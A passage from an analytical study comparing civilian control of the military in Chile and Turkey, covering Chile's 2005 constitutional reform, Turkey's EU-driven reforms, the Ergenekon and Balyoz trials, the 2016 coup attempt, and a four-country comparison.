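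### London and the dialogue table

Pinochet handed the army to General Ricardo Izurieta in March 1998 and took a lifetime seat in the Senate. That October British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge, Baltasar Garzón, and he remained in detention for more than a year. The armed forces only protested in public, whereas in 1990 troops had mobilized after a committee looked into a company belonging to Pinochet's son.

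The contrast is weaker evidence of obedience than it looks, because Frei's government also opposed the arrest, on grounds of parliamentary immunity and national sovereignty, so the officers and their ministers were not in conflict. A better test came after Pinochet returned to Chile in 2000. The new president, the Socialist Ricardo Lagos, refused to protect him from the courts, which lifted his immunity and then indicted him. The service chiefs wanted the National Security Council to meet, and Lagos called a meeting after learning that they would call one themselves if he did not. The council decided nothing, the case went on, and the chiefs accepted this even though some of Izurieta's officers wanted a harder line. The courts eventually suspended the case because of Pinochet's mental condition.

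While Pinochet was still in London, Frei's defence minister, Edmundo Pérez Yoma, convened a dialogue table of officers, human-rights representatives, and religious and social figures, but left out the political parties. It met from August 1999 to June 2000. Many on the right thought the armed forces had betrayed them by taking part, and many on the left suspected a plan to close the cases for good. The officers publicly acknowledged for the first time that human-rights violations had taken place under military rule, and promised to look for information about prisoners who had disappeared. Lagos announced in 2001 that the search had accounted for 180 of them, which disappointed those who had hoped for far more.

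A 1997 reform also changed the membership of the Supreme Court. The court then ruled that a disappearance was a continuing kidnapping until someone found the body, so the 1978 amnesty did not cover it. By 2005 courts had convicted more than 60 officers.

### The agreement of 2004 and Law 20.050

In July 2000 senators from both right-wing parties introduced a bill to abolish the appointed seats, end the Council's right to name members of the Constitutional Tribunal, and give Congress more power to question ministers. Concertación senators had their own bill to let the president dismiss commanders and reduce the Council to an advisory body. The Senate's constitutional committee merged the two bills and spent four years negotiating the details. The parties reached agreement in October 2004, the Senate approved the text in November, and it became Law 20.050 in August 2005.

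| Subject | Before | After Law 20.050 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing a service chief | President needed the Council's agreement | President decides, gives reasons and informs Congress first |
| National Security Council | Four officers and four civilians; officers could convene it | Four officers and five civilians; it advises the president, who alone convenes it |
| Senate | 38 elected members, nine appointed, and former presidents for life | 38 elected members |
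| Guarantee of the institutional order | A duty of the armed forces and the Carabineros | A duty of all state institutions |
| Wartime military courts | Outside the Supreme Court's supervision | Under its supervision |

The law also cut the presidential term from six years to four, which mattered to the right-wing parties because they had lost three presidential elections in a row.

The law left the two-seat electoral districts in place because the right refused to change them, and Congress did not replace that system until 2015. It also kept the amendment thresholds. As *Veto Players and Constitutional Change* (2018) sets out, more than a decade later amendments still needed three fifths of each house, or two thirds for certain chapters. The 1978 amnesty, several of Pinochet's organic laws and the armed forces' tenth of copper sales also remained. Congress did not replace the copper funding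 until 2019.

### Why the right agreed

One explanation for the right's change of mind is that the appointed seats stopped favouring it. Montes and Vial argue that by 2005 the powers Pinochet had designed for himself were passing to the Concertación. Its presidents chose two appointed senators directly and, by influencing who became a judge or a service chief, also influenced who could be appointed later. Former presidents Frei and, from 2006, Lagos would hold seats for life. Appointed senators served eight-year terms, and the next group was due in March 2006, after an election that polls suggested the Concertación would win. *Shifting the Status Quo*, by Fuentes (2018), likewise attributes the right's change of mind to short-term calculation about a balance of power that would hurt it less.

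This explanation fits the details well. The right's own bill abolished the appointed seats and strengthened Congress against a president the right could not beat, but the right refused to change the electoral system, which still favored it. Montes and Vial go too far in predicting a "hopeless minority" for the right. The Concertación could rely on two appointed seats and two former presidents, but the Supreme Court and the Council would choose the other seven appointees, whose votes were harder to predict. National Renewal had also been willing to drop most of the appointed seats in April 1989, when they clearly helped the right, so calculation explains the UDI's change better than National Renewal's.

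It does not explain why the right gave up the military clauses, which its own bill had left mostly alone. Pinochet's loss of standing seems more important here. Joaquín Lavín, the right's candidate in the presidential election of 1999–2000, kept his distance from Pinochet, met relatives of the disappeared and lost by only about three points. Other politicians on the right learned that defending the old regime would lose them votes. In 2004 investigators in the United States found that Pinochet had held more than a hundred secret bank accounts containing over $15 million, and the parties reached their agreement a few months later. The discovery may have helped, although the negotiations were already well advanced.

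A third explanation is that presidents had already won obedience through informal power, so the clauses no longer protected much. By 2004 every senior commander owed his position to a Concertación president, and the forces depended on the government for pay, equipment and foreign postings. This helps explain why officers did not resist, but it does not explain why Congress passed the amendments, since officers had no votes there. Martínez Sarrasague is inconsistent about how much officers had obstructed reform before. He writes that only Congress, not the high command, blocked reform of the Council, yet he also blames military pressure for the failure of earlier bills.

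The appointed seats had stopped favouring the right, which best explains why they were abolished. Pinochet's decline best explains the end of the military clauses, and the presidents' earlier work explains why the change was safe. If the seats had still favoured the right, the officers' obedience alone would probably not have produced the votes to abolish them.

### The rights that officers did not use

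Martínez Sarrasague argues that the armed forces never fully used their formal rights. The National Security Council met only about fifteen times between 1990 and 2000. It never voted, and its military members never convened it, even during the crises of 1990 and 1993. He suggests that the officers respected legality, cared about their public image and did not think one man's troubles justified constraining a president.

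Montes and Vial argue more simply that the extra civilian added in 1989 had made the Council useless to the officers, who could no longer win a vote on their own. Both accounts can be partly right, since even a tied Council could have embarrassed a president. But the argument applies only to the Council. Pinochet used his right to stay in command to the last day, and Stange used his to stay despite Frei's explicit request that he leave. Under Lagos, the chiefs also used the Council as a threat without having to convene it.

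Martínez Sarrasague goes further and claims that the protected rights helped Chile's transition. They ruled out the kind of purges and sudden budget cuts that, in his view, provoked the Argentine army, so civilians had to negotiate. He admits that he cannot point to a particular conflict they prevented. The comparison with Argentina is also difficult, because Argentina's officers had lost a war in 1982 and were fighting among themselves, while Chile's officers were united when they left power.

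### What fifteen years of waiting cost

Couso (2021) argues that the delay changed what the reformers wanted. The Concertación could not alter the dictatorship's economic laws without the consent of parties that admired them. At first it resigned itself to these laws, but it later adopted some of the policies it had once opposed. By the time the appointed senators left, the coalition no longer wanted some of the changes they had been blocking. It is hard to know how much of this shift the Senate caused. Centre-left parties in many countries accepted market economics in the same years, and according to Montes and Vial, the Concertación's leaders were already cautious in 1989.

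Other drawbacks are easier to see. The families of people killed under the dictatorship waited through most of the 1990s for trials. The constitution gained little public acceptance. In a 2003 poll that Montes and Vial quote, only 12 per cent of respondents thought its ideas belonged to all Chileans. The political class made most of the changes alone. No more than 30 people actively helped design the 1989 reforms, and *A Matter of the Few* (2011) finds that constitutional change in Chile has generally involved a small part of the elite. The 2005 reform did not go to a referendum.

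Navia, writing alone, disagrees that the old text did lasting harm. He counts 43 reforms since the return of democracy and thinks Chileans should be proud of building a full democracy under a constitution designed for military tutelage. Montes and Vial also describe Chile as a stable democracy by 1994 at the latest, when the military clauses were almost unchanged. They credit much of that stability to the parties, the courts and long habits of legality that predated Pinochet. Governments in countries without such habits would take a greater risk by delaying reform of military clauses.

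### Control in law and deference in practice

By 2005 the constitution had clearly changed, and officers did not oppose the change. The best recent evidence on whether civilians then used their authority comes from Kenkel and Jenne (2025). *Binding militaries to democratic concepts* compares how Chile and Brazil write defence policy, using official documents, earlier research and interviews. It focuses on civilian deference, in which politicians leave to officers the decisions that the law gives to politicians.

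In Brazil, the group that drafted the first national defence policy in 1995 had 28 members, only three of them civilians, and officers still fill most posts in the defence ministry. In Chile, by contrast, academics and some civil-society representatives joined the preparatory seminars for each white paper, and ministry civilians increasingly set the guidelines. Civilian influence grew gradually. The first two white papers still called the armed forces the guarantors of the institutional order, and the most growth came after the 2005 reform and a 2010 law that reorganised the ministry.

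Kenkel and Jenne consider Chile a comparative success but find gaps that no constitutional amendment could close. The ministry still employs many active and retired officers and lacks the staff to supervise the services properly. The services largely decide what their academies teach in subjects such as political science and ethics, and retired officers usually teach them. There are too few civilian defence experts to replace these officers.

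Kenkel and Jenne also find deference in the tasks Chilean governments now give the armed forces. Soldiers help after earthquakes and wildfires, which makes them popular. Governments have also sent them to deal with social unrest and the conflict involving indigenous Mapuche groups in the south. Since 2019, new laws have allowed them to help control borders, fight organised crime and protect critical infrastructure.

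Elected politicians assigned these tasks to the military, which accepted with some hesitation, worried about its reputation after a series of corruption scandals. But governments did not build enough civilian capacity to do the work. A president can now dismiss the head of the army in a day, but would find it much harder to send soldiers back to barracks without enough police, border staff or emergency workers to replace them.

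## Turkey: reform tied to European Union membership, and what followed when the tie weakened

Chile's elected governments waited fifteen years for the votes to change the military clauses of their constitution. Turkish governments rewrote many comparable rules in less than three years, between October 2001 and August 2004, although the generals had forced a government from office as recently as 1997. The European Union had offered Turkey a large reward with a date attached, and many officers wanted it too. When the reward became less likely, governments kept weakening the military by other means.

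### How the European Union set its terms

Under conditionality, an outside institution grants a benefit only after stated reforms. Turkey applied to join the European Union in 1987, and EU leaders accepted it as a candidate at a summit in Helsinki in December 1999, on the same criteria as other applicants. Those criteria, set at a 1993 summit in Copenhagen, included a market economy and the ability to apply EU law. Membership talks could start only after a candidate met the political criterion, which required "stability of institutions guaranteeing democracy, the rule of law, human rights" and protection for minorities.

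The EU's membership criteria do not mention armies. In *Problems of democratic governance of civil-military relations in Turkey* (2004), the Turkish political scientist Ümit Cizre traces the EU's specific demands about the military to the yearly reports on Turkey that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had published since 1998. In 2001 the Commission named civilian control of the military as a fundamental issue that Turkey had yet to address.

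The same year, EU governments required Turkey to act on this complaint. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 8 March 2001* (2001) lists what Turkey had to do to prepare for membership, including making the National Security Council an advisory body, in line with practice in member states. This was listed as a medium-term task, meaning it would probably take more than a year. Turkey had to respond with its own programme and timetable, and EU aid depended on progress.

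EU leaders set the date at another Copenhagen summit, in December 2002. According to the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Conclusions* (2003), they promised to decide in December 2004, on the Commission's recommendation, whether Turkey met the political criteria, and to open talks "without delay" if it did. Turkey had campaigned for an earlier start, but Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose party had just won a general election, promised to do the "utmost to start the negotiations in 2004", The Irish Times reported in *Turks in grudging acceptance of terms set by EU*.

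These arrangements made the offer more effective than a general promise of membership. The yearly reports showed ministers which laws stood in their way. The European Commission explained in its *2004 Regular Report on Turkey's progress towards accession* that it counted only laws already passed and measures already in force, so a government got no credit for a draft. The fixed date gave ministers a reason not to delay. Opening talks was also a reward they could gain within one term of parliament, whereas membership was perhaps ten years away.

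The offer could deter a coup only if officers believed in it. In the invented example used earlier, a coup is worth 31 to the officers and obedience 20, and a foreign penalty that takes 25 off the value of ruling is enough to stop the coup. But officers who seize power and ruin their country's chance of joining the EU lose only what that chance was worth. If they put the chance at q, the penalty shrinks to 25q, and the coup is worth

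0.7 × (70 − 25q) − 18 = 31 − 17.5q

This falls below 20 only if q is above about 0.63. On these numbers, the offer deters a coup if officers put the chance of membership at two in three, but not if they put it at one in two.

Aydın and Keyman argued in *European Integration and the Transformation of Turkish Democracy* (2004) that the EU had to judge Turkey on its democracy alone, since Turkey could change its laws but not its geography or the religion of its people.

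### From the 2001 amendment to a civilian secretary general

The first step came in October 2001, when parliament amended article 118 of the constitution. A three-party coalition was in government, and Erdoğan's party was not yet a major force in parliament. *The European Union in Turkey* records that the amendment raised the number of civilians on the National Security Council from five to nine, alongside five officers, and stressed the Council's advisory status.

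This change in numbers mattered less than it appeared to, because the Council's influence came from its military-run secretariat rather than from winning votes. The secretariat could demand documents from any ministry and check whether ministries had followed the Council's recommendations. According to Cizre's 2007 study, *Prime Movers, Specific Features and Challenges of Security Sector Reform*, the Council's statute still required the cabinet to give priority to those recommendations until 2003.

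In November 2002 the Justice and Development Party (AKP) won 34 per cent of the vote and almost two thirds of the seats. Its leaders came from the Islamist party that the generals had driven from office in 1997, and many officers suspected that they still shared its aims. Abdullah Gül became prime minister, and Erdoğan replaced him in March 2003.

The new government sent its reforms to parliament in bundles called harmonisation packages. The sixth, in June 2003, loosened the anti-terror laws and the restrictions on the Kurdish language. General Tuncer Kılınç, the Council's secretary general, warned Erdoğan in a letter that the package would "encourage separatism and terrorism". President Ahmet Necdet Sezer vetoed the package, and parliament passed it again in July.

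The seventh package was aimed at Kılınç's office. According to CSIS's *Turkey Update* (2003), ministers did not ask for Kılınç's views but sent a draft to General Hilmi Özkök, the chief of the general staff, and negotiated with him in private. They apparently gave up a clause that would have made Özkök the only officer with a seat on the Council by right, so the service commanders kept their seats. At the last minute, they added a clause that made a deputy prime minister responsible for following up the Council's recommendations. Kılınç sent Erdoğan a second letter, with a copy to Sezer, and the government ignored it.

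Parliament passed the package on 30 July 2003, and it took effect in early August. Its main provisions on the military were:

- The president would appoint the secretary general on the prime minister's proposal, and could choose a civilian.
- The secretariat lost the right to demand documents from ministries and private bodies.
- The Council would meet every two months instead of every month.
- State auditors could examine military spending at parliament's request.

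The generals obtained some secrecy for the audits, RFE/RL (2003) reported. A week earlier they had indicated that they no longer objected to a civilian secretary general, and Erdoğan in turn agreed to wait a year before appointing one.

A regulation of January 2004 barred the secretariat from starting its own investigations into national security and gave the prime minister control of its special funds. Cizre adds that the secretariat shrank from eleven departments to seven and lost 60 per cent of its budget. It also lost the department that had run "psychological operations" on the Turkish public without answering to anyone. In August 2004 Sezer appointed a diplomat, Yiğit Alpogan, as the first civilian secretary general.

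In May 2004, 457 of the 550 deputies voted for another set of constitutional amendments. These ended the general staff's right to choose a member of the board that supervises universities, and they ended the exemption of the armed forces' property from inspection by state auditors. A separate change removed the National Security Council's nominee from the broadcasting regulator.

Parliament abolished the State Security Courts, which tried political offences, at the same time. The officers lost less by this than it sounds, because military judges had already left those courts in 1999. Military courts changed more slowly. RFE/RL reported in July 2003 that they could no longer try civilians in peacetime, but the European Commission found a year later that they still could for certain crimes.

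### Why the General Staff accepted

The government had 366 deputies when parliament passed the seventh package, but CSIS doubted that it could have curbed the military without Özkök's cooperation. One reason he cooperated was that the officers regarded themselves as the heirs of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the general who founded the republic in 1923 and set out to make it a modern Western state. EU membership would complete that project, and Özkök seems to have understood that if the army blocked it, the army would appear to be working against its own goal.

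Cizre's 2004 article is more sceptical. The officers saw themselves both as a vanguard leading Turkey towards the West and as guardians protecting the state from Islamists and Kurdish nationalists. As guardians, the high command did not think membership was worth the wider freedoms it required. Cizre therefore expected the generals to support EU entry as long as they could supervise the process. The bargaining of 2003 fits this well, since Özkök saw the draft before parliament did, helped to change it, and gained a year's delay.

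Open resistance would also have been unpopular. Cagaptay noted in *European Union Reforms Diminish the Role of the Turkish Military* (2003) that most Turks wanted the reforms and that opponents did not want the blame for keeping the country out of Europe. The officers also had a good deal to lose from a confrontation, since they kept their seats on the Council, their courts, their control of promotions, and the law that made them protectors of the republic. In the rule for when officers intervene, the government left A high while the EU lowered W.

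Some officers disagreed with Özkök, who had to deny in public that "young officers" were unhappy with the government. Kılınç retired that August. In 2007 the magazine *Nokta* published diaries that it attributed to Admiral Özden Örnek, who had commanded the navy in 2003 and 2004. They described plans by the heads of other services to overthrow the government. Örnek denied writing the diaries. If they are genuine, Özkök's refusal to join may have stopped a coup, since plotters could hardly have presented their success as certain while the head of the armed forces opposed them.

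Özkök's influence is hard to separate from the EU's. A chief with Kılınç's views might have resisted in 2003, but the prospect of accession also made such a chief easier to isolate. Özkök's successor, General Yaşar Büyükanıt, was much more confrontational after he took over in August 2006. But Turkey's chances of joining the EU had also fallen by then, so comparing the two men does not show whether Özkök or the EU mattered more.

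### Laws ahead of practice

In October 2004 the European Commission concluded that Turkey met the political criteria well enough to open talks, but it also listed what the new laws had not changed. Article 35 of the armed forces' internal service law still gave the military the duty of protecting the republic, much like the guarantor clause in Chile. The law on the National Security Council defined national security so broadly that it could cover almost any policy. Generals continued to comment on politics in speeches and briefings.

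Control over security policy changed slowly. The government's secret statement of threats, the National Security Policy Document, set out which groups the state treated as enemies. Ministers delayed a new version, partly because they didn't want it to name political Islam as a threat. Cizre judges that civilians had more say in the version completed in October 2005 than in earlier ones, but that its content was much the same. Few civilians knew enough about defence to argue with the general staff, and Cizre found that one foundation, TESEV, was almost alone in training them to do so.

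The longest dispute was over the chief of the general staff, who had answered to the prime minister since 1961. His counterparts in most EU countries answered to the defence minister. Turkish officials argued that their arrangement gave the head of government direct control of the armed forces. European officials thought it let the general bypass the defence minister, RFE/RL (2006) reported from a meeting in Brussels. The EU had the better argument about daily administration, because a minister who could not give orders to the general staff was unlikely to build a ministry that could check the staff's budgets and plans.

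At that meeting David Greenwood presented a report for the Centre for European Security Studies, a Dutch institute. He objected to Turks who praised the military for accepting reforms, arguing that officers are servants of the state and should accept them as a matter of course. Ali Karaosmanoğlu, a professor in Ankara, replied that the army was suffering from "reform fatigue" and that reform had succeeded because the government kept talking to the general staff. Karaosmanoğlu's account of 2003 seems right, but Greenwood had identified a weakness in the result. The generals had agreed to Alpogan's appointment beforehand, so it is little evidence of whether the government could overrule them.

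Greenwood also conceded that the EU had no formal blueprint for relations between governments and armies. Cizre goes further in a 2004 article, arguing that the EU based its approach on countries too different from Turkey. The formerly communist states of central and eastern Europe had small, unpopular armies that were used to obeying a party, whereas Turkey's army was large and popular and had helped to found the state. Many eastern European governments also wanted to join NATO, which gave their officers a second reason to reform, but Turkey had been a member since 1952.

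### Stalled talks and an online statement

The Commission's recommendation of October 2004 already made the reward of membership less certain. Bianet's *Commission signals green light for Turkey* reports that the Commission called the talks an "open-ended process whose outcome cannot be guaranteed beforehand" and said Turkey should stay "fully anchored in European structures" whatever happened. In December the European Council, the summit of EU leaders, welcomed Turkey's "decisive progress", and the talks opened on 3 October 2005.

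The membership negotiations soon ran into trouble over Cyprus, which had joined the EU in 2004 while Turkish troops held the north of the island. Turkey refused to open its ports to Cypriot ships, and in December 2006 the EU froze eight of the 35 areas of negotiation. Politicians on the European right also objected to admitting a large Muslim country. Any member state could block any step, so Turkey no longer had a date by which reform would bring a known result.

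The EU still wanted more changes, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2006) published a new list that January, calling for civilian supervision of security strategy and full parliamentary oversight of the military. But the government had already received the reward that had driven its reforms. Cizre thought that the government lost some of its ability to stand up to the armed forces as its enthusiasm for the EU faded.

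The confrontation came in April 2007, when the AKP nominated Gül, then foreign minister, for president. Secular Turks worried that the post Atatürk had held would go to a man with an Islamist past whose wife wore a headscarf. On the night of 27 April, the general staff declared on its website that the armed forces were a party to the argument about secularism and would show their position when necessary.

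The generals issued their threat on a website partly because they no longer had a formal way to make ministers answer. In 1997 they had presented their demands at a meeting of the National Security Council, which had a secretariat to follow them up.

The government replied the next day that the chief of the general staff was a subordinate of the prime minister. EU officials had criticised this arrangement, but it gave the cabinet a simple constitutional argument. The Constitutional Court then annulled the first round of the presidential vote because too few deputies had attended, so Erdoğan called an early election. In July his party won almost 47 per cent of the vote, about twelve points more than in 2002. Parliament elected Gül in August, and the armed forces did not intervene.

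That is better evidence of civilian control than anything from 2003 or 2004, because the generals had objected publicly and lost. Olli Rehn, the EU's enlargement commissioner, had called the episode a test case for the armed forces' respect for democracy, but the election probably influenced the officers more than he did. In previous decades they had moved against weak or divided governments, and this government had just increased its vote.

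### The Ergenekon and Balyoz trials

In June 2007 police found 27 hand grenades in a retired non-commissioned officer's house in Istanbul. Prosecutors connected them to Ergenekon, an alleged secret network of officers, journalists, academics and gangsters planning to create chaos and provoke a coup. Erdoğan described himself as the prosecutor in the case. The European Commission at first saw the trial as a chance to build confidence in Turkish courts.

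The second case, Balyoz ("sledgehammer"), began in January 2010, when the newspaper *Taraf* published documents that seemed to record a plot from 2003. They described a plan by First Army officers to blow up mosques during Friday prayers and provoke a clash with Greece to justify a takeover. In September 2012 a court convicted more than 300 serving and retired officers. The following August, the Ergenekon court sentenced General İlker Başbuğ, chief of the general staff from 2008 to 2010, to life in prison.

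By early 2012, half of Turkey's admirals and one in ten of its serving generals were in prison. The high command could do little to help them. General Işık Koşaner, then chief of the general staff, resigned in July 2011 after arguing with Erdoğan about promotions for officers on trial, and the heads of the army, navy and air force asked to retire early. The government replaced Koşaner with General Necdet Özel, the only senior commander who had stayed.

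Much of the evidence turned out to be false. The Balyoz files were dated 2003, but some used fonts and formats introduced with Microsoft Office 2007, and they named organisations founded years after the supposed plot. A United Nations panel on arbitrary detention criticised the trial court for refusing to appoint experts to examine the files. In June 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled that the trial had violated the defendants' rights, and a new court acquitted all 236 in March 2015. An appeal court overturned the Ergenekon verdicts in 2016, and in 2019 judges found no proof that the organisation had existed.

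The AKP blamed the forgeries on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher who lived in the United States. His movement ran schools and had many supporters in the police and the courts. It had been the AKP's ally against the secular establishment until the two fell out in 2013, when prosecutors opened corruption cases against people close to the government. Gülen denied any part in the forgeries. In 2015 Erdoğan said that he and the whole country had been misled, but his government had publicly defended the trials and benefited from them for years.

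The acquittals make the convictions useless as evidence of a plot, so the convictions cannot support the claim that the trials saved Turkey from a coup. Some officers may still have thought about a coup in 2003 or 2004, and the disputed diaries may contain some truth.

### The 2010 referendum and the 2013 law

While the trials were under way, the government also changed the rules. In February 2010 it cancelled a protocol that had let the army conduct internal security operations without permission from civilian officials. On 12 September 2010, thirty years to the day after the last coup, 58 per cent of voters approved a set of constitutional amendments. These had three main effects on the armed forces:

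- Military courts could try only military offences, and crimes against the state went to civilian courts.
- Officers dismissed by the Supreme Military Council, which decides promotions and discharges, could appeal to a court.
- The leaders of the 1980 coup lost their immunity from prosecution.

The same package enlarged the Constitutional Court and changed how members were chosen for the board that appoints judges and prosecutors. Voters had to accept or reject the package as a whole. The Commission welcomed it, but critics warned that the government and its allies would dominate the new board. The prosecutors then pursuing the officers depended on that board for their careers.

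In July 2013 parliament rewrote article 35, which officers had cited to justify coups. The armed forces now had to defend the country against foreign threats, deter attacks and carry out missions abroad that parliament had approved. The European Commission had pointed out the problem in 2004, when officers and politicians most believed in membership, but the change came nine years later, after the talks had stalled and the generals could no longer resist. This timing suggests that conditionality was not the main cause.

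### The coup attempt of July 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul, and tanks moved through Ankara. The plotters seized the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, and their pilots bombed parliament. They forced a presenter at the state broadcaster to read a statement announcing that the armed forces had taken power. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters, before the attempt collapsed the next morning.

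The plotters were trying to convince other officers that they had already won, as Singh's account of coups would predict. But private television channels stayed on air, and one broadcast a video call in which Erdoğan asked people to go out into the streets, which thousands did. The commander of the First Army said publicly that only a small group was involved. Officers who had not yet chosen a side could see that others were refusing to join.

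The government said Gülen had ordered the coup, and courts later convicted thousands of people on that basis. He denied it until his death in 2024. According to most accounts, officers linked to his movement played a leading part, but it is less clear whether all the participants belonged to it or knew what they were joining. Many people expected the Supreme Military Council, which was due to meet in August, to dismiss officers suspected of such links, and if the plotters expected this too, their coup was preventive.

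The trials may have helped make the coup attempt possible. They removed hundreds of secularist officers, and officers connected to the movement seem to have filled some of the vacancies. Powell's doubts about purges fit this case, but for a reason he does not emphasise. The trials left one group of officers too weak to attempt a coup and put members of another group in posts from which they could.

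Changing the membership of the National Security Council by law weakened the chiefs as political actors, but it did not affect personal networks within the officer corps. The plotters of the 2016 coup attempt depended on those networks and acted against the chiefs' wishes.

### The purge and the new command structure

The government declared a state of emergency within a week, and it lasted two years. By the end of July 2016 ministers had dismissed 149 generals and admirals, more than 40 percent of the total. Over the two years the state dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, including about 4,000 judges and prosecutors.

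Emergency decrees changed the armed forces faster than any harmonisation package had. Within a few weeks the government closed the military high schools and put the academies under a new university with a civilian rector. It moved military hospitals to the health ministry and gave ministers a majority on the Supreme Military Council. The service commanders now answered to the defence minister. In April 2017, 51 per cent of voters approved constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. The amendments also abolished military courts in peacetime, apart from disciplinary ones. International observers said the referendum campaign had not been fair.

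In July 2018, after winning election to the new presidency, Erdoğan placed the chief of the general staff under the defence minister by decree. This ended the dispute with the EU over the chief's position. Akar, the first minister to supervise the general staff, had been its chief until that week. Another former chief, General Yaşar Güler, succeeded him as minister in 2023.

Almost everything European officials had asked for had now happened, although by very different methods:

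| Demand | Main change | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| An advisory National Security Council | 2001–2003 | Amendment and ordinary law, after talks with the general staff |
| Civilians out of military courts | 2010 | Amendment and referendum |
| A narrower legal duty for the armed forces | 2013 | Ordinary law |
| Civilian control of the gendarmerie, the rural police force | 2016 | Emergency decree |
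| Chief of staff under the defence minister | 2018 | Presidential decree |
| Full parliamentary oversight of the military | Not achieved | |

Only the item in the last row would limit the president as well as the generals. In June 2018 EU governments concluded that Turkey was moving away from the Union and that the accession talks had come to a standstill.

### Democratic and partisan control

By 2018 elected officials in Turkey had fuller control of the armed forces than at any time since 1960, but that does not show whom the armed forces would obey if another party won office.

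Under democratic control, officers obey whoever lawfully holds office, and parliament and the courts can check the orders they receive. Under partisan control, they obey a particular party or leader, their careers depend on its favour, and its opponents have reason to doubt that they would obey a different government. The two can look identical while the same party stays in power. The AKP has governed Turkey continuously since 2002, so no opposition government has tested whether the armed forces would obey it.

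On one reading of these events, the EU reforms prevented a coup until the AKP had other means of protecting itself. The party was most vulnerable in its first years, when it had a third of the vote and faced a hostile officer corps. The prospect of membership gave the military more to lose by intervening and gave officers like Özkök a reason to compromise. By the time that prospect faded, the party had the electoral support it had lacked in 2003, and it later gained the support of the courts and the power to purge.

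The order of events supports this, as does the generals' decision in 2007 to post a statement on their website rather than send in tanks. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how likely a coup was. The armed forces had not taken power directly since 1980, and the best-known evidence that they were planning to in 2003 and 2004 is a set of diaries that their supposed author disowned and a set of forged files.

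The other reading is that the reforms moved the armed forces from military to partisan control. Its supporters can cite the false evidence that removed the party's enemies from the high command, the rearranged judiciary, and the president's power to choose commanders with few checks. They can also cite a recent disciplinary case. In August 2024 a group of newly commissioned lieutenants raised their swords after their graduation ceremony and chanted that they were Mustafa Kemal's soldiers. In January 2025 the defence ministry expelled five of them and three of their superiors. An army may reasonably punish an unauthorised oath, but many Turks doubted that lieutenants who had praised the president would have lost their careers.

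This reading fits the period after 2010 much better than the one before it. A coalition that did not include the AKP made the first changes, and the largest opposition party supported the amendments of May 2004. The changes came in packages that also strengthened free speech and defendants' rights. It would be wrong to treat them as the first stage of a plan to capture the armed forces, even if they later made such a capture easier.

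Both readings can be correct, because preventing a coup and establishing democratic control are different achievements. The EU had asked for officers who obeyed ministers, and for courts and a parliament that could restrain ministers. While membership seemed close, a government that wanted it had to deliver some of both. Once membership no longer seemed close, the AKP kept extending its control over the military, which increased its own power, and reversed much of the progress on courts and parliament.

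It is uncertain how much the EU could have changed this. A more credible offer of membership after 2005 might have protected the judges, but Erdoğan's government might also have abandoned the offer once it required giving up control of the courts. Governments in Hungary weakened the country's courts after it joined, so membership itself would not have guaranteed the judges' protection.

### Relations in 2026

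Turkey is still formally a candidate for EU membership in 2026, but it has not opened a new area of negotiation since June 2016. Foreign governments now offer it military benefits without the old conditions. Police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival, in March 2025, and a court jailed him pending trial on corruption charges. Britain agreed that October to sell Turkey twenty Typhoon fighters, and NATO chose Ankara for its July 2026 summit.

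The armed forces stayed out of the protests that followed İmamoğlu's arrest. Democratic control requires this, but a government with partisan control would also want it, so it doesn't show which kind of control Turkey has. The military's political role at home may shrink further if the conflict with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) ends, because for decades that war gave the generals their strongest argument for a say in domestic policy. The PKK, which had fought the state since 1984, announced in May 2025 that it would dissolve.

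## Order of steps, outside anchors and bargaining compared, with attempts that ended in coups

Turkey took seventeen years to remove the kind of rights from its officers that Portugal removed in six, and it suffered a coup attempt during that time. The table counts from the first right officers lost to the last. Turkey finished only in 2018, so the bottom row gives each country's position twenty years after its reforms began.

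| | Portugal | Spain | Chile | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years taken | 6 (1976–82) | 12 (1977–89) | 16 (1989–2005) | 17 (2001–18) |
| First right removed | Councillors' regional commands; Council's lead in choosing the chiefs | Separate ministries for each service | Majority on the National Security Council | Half the seats on the National Security Council |
| Last right removed | Making military law and judging other laws | Separate schooling for each service | Protection of the chiefs from dismissal | Chief of staff's independence from the defence minister |
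| Who held the veto | Council of the Revolution; for amendments, any third of parliament | Nobody in law; officers could threaten revolt | Right-wing parties, with the appointed senators | President could return bills; general staff had informal influence |
| Voting majority | 195 of 250 deputies | Absolute majority needed in 1984; government held 202 of 350 seats | Three fifths or two thirds of each house | 457 of 550 deputies in 2004; 58 and 51 per cent in referendums |
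| Outside anchor | European Community (joined 1986) | European Community (joined 1986) | None | EU candidacy from 1999 |
| What officers received or kept | Council seats until 1982; promotions up to colonel | Higher pay; early exit on full pay; equipment | Minimum budget; copper money; career rules that were hard to amend | A year's delay; some secrecy in audits; seats on the Council |
| After twenty years | Ministers in control | Ministers in control | President could dismiss the chiefs; copper money still automatic | President in control, parliament weak; coup attempt in 2016 |

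The durations depend on which right counts as the last one. Portugal's reforms took six years, or about fifteen if they ended only when the defence ministry began to run the services effectively, which Maxwell put in the early 1990s. On the longer count, Portugal looks no faster than Spain. Chile's reforms took sixteen years, or thirty if the copper money counts.

The majorities are also weak evidence of how much agreement a reform needs. Portugal, Chile and Turkey required large majorities for constitutional amendments, so reformers there had no choice. Spain's main law needed only an absolute majority, and González's Socialist government passed it over conservative opposition without provoking the army. Freitas do Amaral may still be right that a broad majority discourages officers from resisting.

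### Did control of appointments come first?

A government that chooses the commanders before it removes their legal powers should meet less resistance, because the people best placed to organise a revolt would owe it their jobs. Only Portugal clearly followed this order, and only in part. Eanes took over the choice of service chiefs six years before the Council lost its legal powers, but he was a general himself, and ministers had no say in the choice until 1982.

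In January 1984, Spain passed a law demoting the joint chiefs, and the cabinet replaced them within a week, in the same month. Chile's officers lost their majority on the National Security Council in 1989, before any elected president had taken office and while Pinochet still commanded the army. Chile removed the main military clauses from its constitution only in 2005, by which time Concertación presidents had appointed every senior commander. Turkey's parliament cut back the country's National Security Council between 2001 and 2004, but the government did not firmly control promotions until the high command resigned in 2011.

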